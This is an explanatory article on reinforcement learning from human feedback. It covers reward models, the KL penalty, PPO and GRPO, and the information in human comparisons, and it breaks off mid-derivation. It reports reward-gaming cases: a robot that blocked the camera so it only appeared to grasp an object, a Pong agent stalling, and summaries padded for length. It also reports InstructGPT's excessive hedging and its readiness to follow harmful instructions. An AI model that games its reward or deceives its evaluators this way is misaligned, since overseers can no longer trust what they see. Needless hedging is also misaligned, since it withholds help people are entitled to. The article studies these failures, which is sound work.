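# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: its role, its limits and proposals to rely on it less

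## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what did it change?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare two examples of the system's behaviour and say which is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to behave in ways that this model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of RLHF in 2017, using simulated robots and video games. Most people first encountered its results in ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, and the developers of most leading language models have used RLHF since.

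### Prediction, imitation and reward

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, adjusting it to make each actual next token more probable. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the text itself contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. In supervised learning, the model is adjusted in the same way, but people provide the answers. For example, a person writes a good reply to a question, and training makes that reply more probable.

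In reinforcement learning, a system learns without being shown a correct answer. It tries something, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to do whatever earned more reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. It can turn the heater on or off, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings. After many trials, it heats the room when the room is cold. The rule it has learned, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, is called its policy. A language model is also a policy, because it gives a probability to every possible answer to a prompt (the user's question or instruction).

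The thermostat could learn in two ways. It could repeat whatever has earned reward in the past without learning how the room responds, which is model-free reinforcement learning. Or it could learn how fast the room warms and cools and use that to predict the effect of each switch setting, which is model-based reinforcement learning. The "model" in both names means a model of the environment, not the network that acts in it. RLHF for chatbots is normally model-free, and there is very little environment to model anyway. As Lambert points out, the prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the answer doesn't affect the next prompt, and the whole answer earns a single reward. The policy also starts out as a capable language model, whereas a textbook reinforcement learner starts from nothing.

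An example shows why a good predictor of text needs further training. Lambert gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had only learned to predict text. It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3, a model that had been through RLHF and other tuning, replied in two sentences with Bush's name and dates in office. The first output is a reasonable guess at what a web page might contain, but it isn't what anyone asking the question wants. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task".

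### Why people compare answers

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever earns reward, so the obvious way to get good answers is to write down a reward for them. The thermostat's reward takes one line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as robot tasks whose rewards are much harder to write. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function. A designer can use a rough substitute, but the robot will then often satisfy it without doing the job.

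Text has the same problem. Researchers had long graded automatic summaries with ROUGE, a score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one a person wrote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) checked how often the higher-scoring summary in a pair was also the one their human labellers preferred. This happened about 57% of the time for pairs from ordinary supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for pairs from their better models, which were tuned with human feedback.

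Imitation avoids the need for a formula but has its own faults. Stiennon and colleagues noted that training a model to reproduce human text treats important errors, such as an invented fact, the same as trivial ones, such as a different synonym. It also teaches the model to copy bad examples along with good ones. Imitation also requires people to write the examples, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field, observe that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one. They add that qualities like tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate.

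Researchers can sometimes write such a reward by hand, and they did so for the best-known demonstration of the method, a simulated robot doing backflips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), they spent two hours writing a formula that essentially rewarded the speed of backward roll, with bonuses for height and a couple of other quantities. The formula produced a backflip, but human comparisons took less time and produced a more elegant one. No comparable formula exists for a good answer to an arbitrary question.

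### The three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the standard three-stage method for applying reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them by imitation. It comes out of this stage answering questions instead of continuing them.
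2. **Reward model.** The tuned model produces several answers to each prompt and people say which they prefer. A second network, usually built from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, trains until the preferred answers tend to get the higher numbers.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores every answer, and an algorithm (classically one named proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable.

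In the third stage, the reward model scores answers in place of the labellers, so a few tens of thousands of human judgements can guide a much larger amount of training. But its scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data. The third stage therefore includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the first stage. Developers can also repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers and training a new reward model on them.

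### Robots and video games, 2017

Earlier systems had also learned from human ratings. In TAMER (2009), a person rated an agent's actions and the agent learned a reward from the ratings. This approach was hard to extend because a reinforcement learner may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience to master a video game, and nobody has time to grade all of it.

Christiano and colleagues trained an agent by having people grade less than 1% of its behaviour. The agent acted in a simulated world, and a second network, the reward predictor, supplied its rewards. From time to time, the program showed a person two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. The person could pick the better one, call them equal or decline to compare them. The reward predictor trained on these answers while the agent trained on the predictor's output, so new comparisons always concerned the agent's current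 behaviour. For most of the benchmark tasks, the people comparing clips were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They typically took three to five seconds per pair, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

The researchers first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used afterwards to score it. With 700 comparisons, the method did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 artificial comparisons, which a program generated from the true reward, it did slightly better than training on the true reward directly. The researchers guessed that the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. On most tasks, human comparisons were between half as useful and just as useful as artificial ones.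 They were more useful on a task with a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions asked judges to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright.

Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each game. The agents learned a good deal on most and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, which helped the agent get past a stage where random exploration rarely succeeds. In Qbert, the agent never got beyond the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

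The backflip came from a further set of experiments, on behaviours for which the simulator had no reward. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the simulated robot practised for about 70 hours. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in the game Enduro learned from about 1,300 to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers gave the feedback for these three behaviours themselves, so the results give less support than the benchmark tasks do to the idea that anyone can teach a machine this way. Each result with human judges also came from a single run. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that computing cost about $25 and labour about $36 at the US minimum wage, so they concluded that cutting the number of comparisons much further would bring little benefit.

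Two of the failures resemble problems that later appeared in language models. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The predictor had captured only part of the goal, and the agent had moved on to behaviour that no judge had seen. OpenAI described another case, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the human judges, and the researchers had to add visual markers to help the judges perceive depth.

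### Summaries, 2020

In 2019 a group at OpenAI applied the method to language models, but the labellers approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues tried again with better data. They took Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries, and had about 123,000 after filtering. They trained their labellers in detail, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking agreement. Labellers ended up agreeing with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The dataset they released has 64,832 comparisons.

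Labellers compared each model's summary with the one the post's own author had written. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when it came from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, and a rough measure of its size) trained with human feedback. For a model about ten times larger that had only imitated the human summaries, the figure was 43%. By these figures, feedback improved the summaries more than a tenfold increase in size did, and the small model surpassed the human writers it had started out imitating. The advantage also carried over to a different kind of text. A 6.7-billion-parameter model with feedback only on Reddit posts summarised news articles almost as well as a model trained on news summaries.

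The model trained with feedback won partly because its summaries were longer. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models converged to the longest length allowed. When the researchers corrected for this, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate against the human summaries fell by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. I think the difference in resources matters more for judging the method. The feedback took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality written summaries for the supervised model to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that training with this much feedback beats imitating summaries found on Reddit, but it doesn't show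 how imitation would have done on the same budget.

### InstructGPT, 2022

OpenAI next extended the method from summarising, a single narrow task, to anything its customers might ask of GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020. GPT-3 could do a great deal with a well-crafted prompt but was poor at following plain instructions. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options.

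Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers for the supervised stage, which used about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, they ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. More than 96% were in English, and nearly half asked for a piece of writing. The resulting models, named InstructGPT, came in three sizes.

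Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the models had not simply learned the tastes of the original 40 labellers. These comparisons don't show how much reinforcement learning added, because InstructGPT had also gone through a supervised stage, which raised labellers' ratings on its own, while GPT-3 had no tuning at all.

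InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time against 41%) on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model in the headline result. People preferred its answers, but it did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size.

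Safety improved only modestly. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when prompted to be toxic, InstructGPT was much worse than GPT-3, because a model that follows instructions better also follows harmful ones better. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on tests for social bias.

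After reinforcement learning, however, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests: two of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), one in which the model picks a sensible ending for a passage (HellaSwag), and translation from French to English. The researchers called this an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would not adopt a safety technique that made their models less capable. They therefore mixed the original training into the third stage, so that the model kept practising next-token prediction on ordinary text while it learned to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This reduced the drop on every test and lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, with hardly any change in labellers' preferences. DROP, SQuAD and translation stayed somewhat below GPT-3. A stronger KL penalty, the more obvious fix, worked less well because it lowered the reward a lot and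 never fully restored the reading scores.

InstructGPT also made some new kinds of mistake. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories from unnamed experts. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, which may have led the reward model to favour hedging too much.

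Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning of the largest model together took under 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argued that so little training could not have taught the model much that was new, and that it was better to think of the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. In the same announcement, in January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its paying developers. ChatGPT followed ten months later, and OpenAI said that it had used the same methods with slight differences in how it collected the data.

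These results come from models that are now several generations old, so the percentages don't describe current systems, but they had a lasting effect on how developers improve language models. Before 2022, the usual way was to make the model bigger. InstructGPT made a strong case that a small amount of human judgement could improve a model for its users more than a hundredfold increase in size. By 2026, according to Lambert, RLHF had become one part of a longer sequence of tuning methods, some of which use no human judgements.

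RLHF combines two separable parts: human feedback, which defines what the model should aim for, and reinforcement learning, which trains the model toward that aim. Liu and colleagues describe later methods that train directly on people's comparisons, with no reward model or reinforcement learning stage, and others that keep reinforcement learning but take the reward from an AI judge or an automatic check. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to rely mainly on planning with a learned model of the world and use reinforcement learning only a little. Critics of RLHF agree that some part of it should be reduced, but they disagree about whether that part is the human feedback or the reinforcement learning.

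## How do people's comparisons change a language model?

A labeller's choice changes the language model, or policy, only indirectly. The choice changes the reward model, and the reward model's scores then change the policy. Liu and colleagues' running example is a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model from Google, named Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that this was correct as of its last update and a suggestion to check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. In most RLHF projects, both answers would come from versions of the model being trained, but the calculations are the same.

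### What the labeller records

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rate each answer to a prompt from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. Labellers then ranked all the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. While collecting the training data, the researchers told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed this priority for the final evaluation, so the reward model learned a somewhat different standard from the one labellers used to judge the finished models.

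The researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings, which they split into pairs after dropping ties. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

### From choices to scores

The reward model has to turn these choices into a number for each answer. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

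P(A beats B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When the scores are equal, the probability that people choose A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point, 88% if it leads by two and 95% if it leads by three. Each extra point multiplies the odds that A wins by e, about 2.7. One testable prediction of the model is that if A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, people will choose A over C 88% of the time.

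Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model starts out wrong about South Africa, scoring the Zuma answer 1.2 and the Ramaphosa answer 0.2. The Ramaphosa answer trails by 1, so the model gives only a 27% chance to the choice the person made, and the loss is 1.31. Training then raises the Ramaphosa score and lowers the Zuma score, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, here 0.73. Once the Ramaphosa answer leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 and the strength has dropped to 0.27.

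The force never reaches zero, so repeating a single comparison forever would widen the gap between the two scores without limit. Disagreement between people normally prevents this. If 73 people out of 100 prefer the first answer, the average loss is lowest when the gap is about 1. The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose one answer over the other, and is a poor measure of how much better they think it is. If everyone slightly preferred an answer with a typing error removed, the gap would be very large.

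The comparison can affect other answers only by changing the network's weights. The reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called features. Liu and colleagues give the list's length as 4,096 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 12,288 for GPT-3. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If training changed only this layer, fitting the reward model would be logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the difference between the two answers' features. In practice, training adjusts the whole network, so the features change too.

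Training partly rewards every feature that distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one. The Ramaphosa answer was correct, but it was also longer, more cautious and more polite, and we can't tell from this comparison which of these qualities the person cared about. Only other comparisons, in which the correct answer is the shorter or blunter one, can separate them. If the training data had too few such comparisons, we would expect the excessive hedging seen in InstructGPT.

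The reward model can also memorise its training data. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs together, it overfitted after a single pass, because each of nine answers to a prompt appeared in eight different pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this and took less computation, since the model scored each of the nine answers only once for all 36 pairs. They used one reward model, with 6 billion parameters, for policies of all three sizes, because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters was less stable.

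### Only differences count

Adding 10 to the scores of both answers about South Africa doesn't change the difference between them, so every prediction stays the same. The added amount can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that all these versions of the reward imply the same preferences, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

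A score on its own therefore means very little. If the reward model gives 3 to an answer about South Africa and 1 to a poem, it doesn't follow that the answer is better, because nobody compared them. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting all the scores so that the answers their labellers had written averaged 0. The size of a one-point difference, however, can be checked against the data, because doubling every score would change a predicted 73% preference to 88%.

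### The policy's objective

The third stage of training uses the scores to change the policy. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π₀(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to it. For each prompt, the policy should maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the KL penalty, named for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the policy's answers, and it is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability. The developer chooses the number β, which sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model.

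One can also think of each answer as earning a net reward:

net reward = r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The penalty is 0.69β for an answer that the policy has made twice as probable as it was in the reference model, and zero for an answer whose probability is unchanged. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm becomes a sum over tokens, and InstructGPT's training applied the penalty at each token.

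The penalty guards against the failures that strong optimisation of a learned reward can cause. According to Rafailov and colleagues, it also keeps the model's answers varied. Without it, the best policy would give the single highest-scoring answer to a prompt every time.

### The best possible policy

With the penalty, this objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes three steps. First, write the reward r(y) as β × log(exp(r(y)/β)), which changes nothing, where exp(x) means e to the power x. The net reward then becomes a single logarithm:

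net reward = β × log( π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) )

Next, look at the quantity π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). It is positive for every answer the reference model could give, but it doesn't add up to 1 over all answers, so it isn't yet a set of probabilities. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Finally, substitute π⋆ into the net reward and average over the policy's answers. The whole objective becomes

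β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π⋆)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is a divergence, which can't be negative and is zero only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ is the best policy. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1.

At this optimum every answer earns the same net reward, β × log Z. If one answer earned more than another, the policy could improve by shifting probability towards it. The arbitrary zero point of the scores does not affect the optimal policy, because adding a constant to every answer's reward multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method that trains on the comparisons without reinforcement learning, is based on the same formula solved for the reward instead of the policy.

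### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the least likely answer has the highest score.

With β = 1, the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(2) = 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79. Dividing each product by this sum gives the optimal probabilities, 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With β = 0.5, the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and the optimal probabilities are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. The table also includes a much higher and a much lower β.

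| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| β = 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

When β is high, the policy stays almost where it started. Lowering β increases both the reward and the divergence from the starting policy, until nearly all the probability is on the top-scoring answer. The result depends on the ratio of reward to β, so halving β has the same effect as doubling all the scores.

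C leads B by one point, which in the Bradley–Terry model means that people prefer C by 2.7 to 1. When β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of C against B by the same 2.7, from 0.67 to 1.81. At lower values of β, the policy exaggerates people's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, at which a one-point lead would multiply the odds by exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, although more than a quarter of people prefer the other answer.

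By the same arithmetic, a small β makes it easy for the policy to take up answers that the reference model would almost never give. An answer that starts out 1,000 times less probable than another needs a reward 6.9β higher to become equally probable. With β = 1, this means that people must prefer it 99.9% of the time. With β = 0.02, the reward need only be 0.14 higher, which corresponds to a preference of about 53%, and a reward model's error can easily be that large. An answer to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

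InstructGPT probably never came close to this extreme optimum, because its reinforcement learning stage stopped after 256,000 answers, about eight for each prompt. The value of β alone doesn't show how far a model has moved, since the length of training can limit that movement just as much.

### The policy gradient

The optimum is easy to calculate on paper with three answers but impossible to calculate for real text, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Training instead moves the policy towards the optimum in small steps, using answers that the policy has generated.

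The basic method is the policy gradient. For any answer, the algorithm can calculate how to change the network's weights to make that answer slightly more probable. It generates an answer, gets its reward and moves the weights in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. It uses only the reward model's output, so it can work without access to the model's internals. A rule of calculus guarantees that, averaged over many generated answers, these moves point in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

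Individual updates can be very misleading, though. Suppose the reward model had scored the three answers 10, 11 and 12, which expresses the same preferences. Each update would then strongly raise the probability of whichever answer the policy had generated, even the worst. Over many samples these increases would balance out, because probabilities must add up to 1 and raising one lowers the others. With only a few samples, the result would depend largely on which answers the policy happened to generate.

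The remedy is to subtract a baseline from each reward, usually an estimate of the average reward for that prompt. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. In the example, the reference model's average reward is 10.7, so the advantages are −0.7 for A, +0.3 for B and +1.3 for C, the same as with the original scores. Training now makes A less probable whenever the policy generates it. Subtracting the same number from every answer's reward makes the updates much less noisy without changing their average direction. It also removes the arbitrary constant that the comparisons left undetermined.

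The net reward is the reward minus the KL penalty. The policy and the reference model start out identical, so the penalty is zero at first. As C becomes more probable, its penalty grows and its advantage shrinks. With β = 1, all three answers have a net reward of 1.03 when C's probability reaches 0.53. Every advantage is then zero and the policy stops changing, so in this simple case the policy gradient settles at the optimum given by the formula.

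### Proximal policy optimisation

Generating answers with a large model is slow, so using each batch for several updates saves time. After the first update, however, the answers no longer come from the current policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated updates on the same data often changed the policy so much that they ruined it. Their algorithm, PPO, limits the incentive for such large changes.

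For each token, PPO divides the token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. This ratio starts at 1. If the token has a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective until the ratio reaches 0.8. This limit, called clipping, doesn't apply to changes in the wrong direction. If an update has lowered the ratio to 0.7 for a token with a positive advantage, the full gradient for raising it remains.

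Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that acting at random earned 0 and the best result on each task earned 1. Clipping with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 scored 0.82 on average, while the best version that used a KL penalty between successive policies scored 0.74. Without either, the average was −0.39, which was negative only because of a very bad result on one task. The policies were tiny networks with two layers of 64 units, so the results support the principle but don't show how much clipping matters for a language model. InstructGPT's training needed clipping less, because Ouyang and colleagues, who used the same limits, split each batch of 512 answers into eight parts and used each part only once.

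Clipping limits how fast the policy changes by comparing it with its own version from a few updates earlier. Many small, clipped updates could still take the policy far from the reference model. The KL penalty limits that total distance by comparing the two directly.

For its baseline, PPO uses another network, called the value network, which takes the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the reward still to come. If the prediction rises after a token, that token gets a positive advantage. The reward model scores only the complete answer, so PPO uses these predictions to try to work out which tokens deserve credit for the score, a problem called credit assignment. If the predictions are wrong, PPO will credit the wrong tokens, and the value network has to learn to predict at every token from a score that usually arrives only at the last one.

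### Group relative policy optimisation

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced an algorithm without a value network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them all and uses the group's average score as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

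If four answers score 0, 1, 1 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Training then uses PPO's clipping, but adds the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. DeepSeek generated 64 answers to each question and set the KL penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.04.

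Because of how reward models learn, their scores are meaningful only in comparison with other answers to the same prompt, and GRPO uses them only in that way. But GRPO does not try to work out which part of an answer earned the reward unless the developer supplies a score for each step, which DeepSeek also tried.

Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to justify when the scores come from human comparisons. If the four answers had scored 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, their advantages would be exactly the same as before. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that leads by 0.01 is preferred only slightly more than half the time. The division discards the overall size of the gaps between scores, which the comparisons had established, and makes the policy learn as much from trivial differences as from clear ones. It also changes the balance between reward and KL penalty from prompt to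 prompt, so training no longer aims at exactly the optimum derived above.

DeepSeek tested GRPO on mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it reached 88.2% on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and 51.7% on MATH (competition problems). It scored higher than the version before reinforcement learning on every test, including tests unlike its training questions. But its reward model was trained on whether answers were correct, not on people's preferences, so these results are weak evidence of how GRPO performs with human feedback.

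DeepSeek also tried repeating the process in rounds. After each round it updated the reward model on the policy's new answers, with 10% of older data mixed in, and made the current policy the new reference model. The KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves in a single round, but not how far it drifts from the original model.

### What has to be in memory, and what developers use

The main attraction of GRPO is that it needs less memory. PPO has to keep four networks available at once.

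| | Policy | Value network | Reward model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | trained | trained | frozen | frozen |
| GRPO | trained | none | frozen | frozen |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | trained | none | frozen | none |

Some descriptions of PPO, including *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), count three networks because they leave out the reward model. A frozen network needs memory only for its weights. A network in training also needs memory for its gradients (the adjustments calculated for each weight) and for the running averages that the training algorithm keeps, so removing the value network saves more memory than removing a reference model of the same size. The saving also depends on the value network's size. DeepSeek describes it as typically comparable in size to the policy, but for the largest InstructGPT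 it had 6 billion parameters and the policy had 175 billion, so removing it would have saved very little.

PPO was the standard choice in the early years of RLHF for language models. Liu and colleagues list several systems that used it, including OpenAI's first experiments with text in 2019, InstructGPT and Meta's Llama 2. DeepSeek then adopted GRPO for its general-purpose models. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that both V2 and V3 used GRPO, and that this stage of training brought V3 closer to human preferences and raised its benchmark scores. Later algorithms have built on GRPO. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook has sections on two newer methods, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) and clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO), alongside PPO and GRPO. The textbook's coverage is good evidence of which methods researchers work with, but weaker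 evidence of which ones any particular company uses for its best models.

Some researchers have also dropped the KL penalty. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), which proposes a variant of GRPO, leaves it out for simplicity and to save memory, following an earlier variant, Dr. GRPO. This amounts to setting β to zero, so the objective is highest when the model gives all the probability to the top-scoring answer. That is much easier to defend when the score comes from checking a mathematical answer than when it comes from a network's prediction of what people prefer.

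## How much does the feedback tell the model?

Critics of RLHF often complain that it gives a model very little to learn from. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, quantified this complaint by comparing how many bits of information different kinds of learning get from each training sample. A bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. In "pure" reinforcement learning, the system receives a single reward once in a while, which LeCun counted as a few bits for some samples. In supervised learning, it predicts a category or a few numbers that people have supplied, which provides 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. In self-supervised learning, it predicts any part of its input from any other part, such as the next frames of a video, which provides millions of bits per sample. LeCun compared the three to a cake, with self-supervised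 learning as the sponge, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry.

The millions of bits come from video, and text supplies much less. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes at most about 16 bits. For most of training, the next token supplies only about 3 bits because the model can already partly predict it. A 300-token passage therefore supplies about 900 bits, while a person's comparison of two 300-token answers supplies at most one bit, and less in practice because people's choices are noisy. The comparison is also hard to use because it doesn't identify which part of an answer mattered.

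### How often people agree

Ouyang and colleagues report that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, who had not taken a screening test, agreed on 77.3%. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so both figures are about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Newer datasets give similar results. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. They agreed more often on law and science than on the arts and daily life. *TaP* (2025) found agreement of nearly 80% on 300 samples. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 people judged each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended questions and often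 disagreed.

Some datasets look far more consistent. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), with 40,476 comparisons, reports a kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and InstructGPT's 72.6% would correspond to about 0.45. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. Discarding ratings that disagree also raises kappa, whether or not the remaining ratings are more accurate. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after several changes, including collecting up to five ratings per sample and keeping the three that agreed most.

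People also judge the same comparison differently at different times. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, without showing them their earlier choices. They chose the same response 68% of the time. The sample is tiny, but if the figure is roughly right, much of the disagreement between labellers comes from people's own inconsistency rather than differences in taste.

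### What a comparison is worth

Agreement rates can be turned into bits with a few assumptions. Suppose that one of the two answers really is better, that every labeller picks it with the same probability p, and that labellers make their mistakes independently. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If they agree 73% of the time, p is 0.84. A label that is right 84% of the time leaves some doubt about which answer is better, and the information it carries is one bit minus that doubt. If either answer was equally likely to be better beforehand, this comes to

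information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

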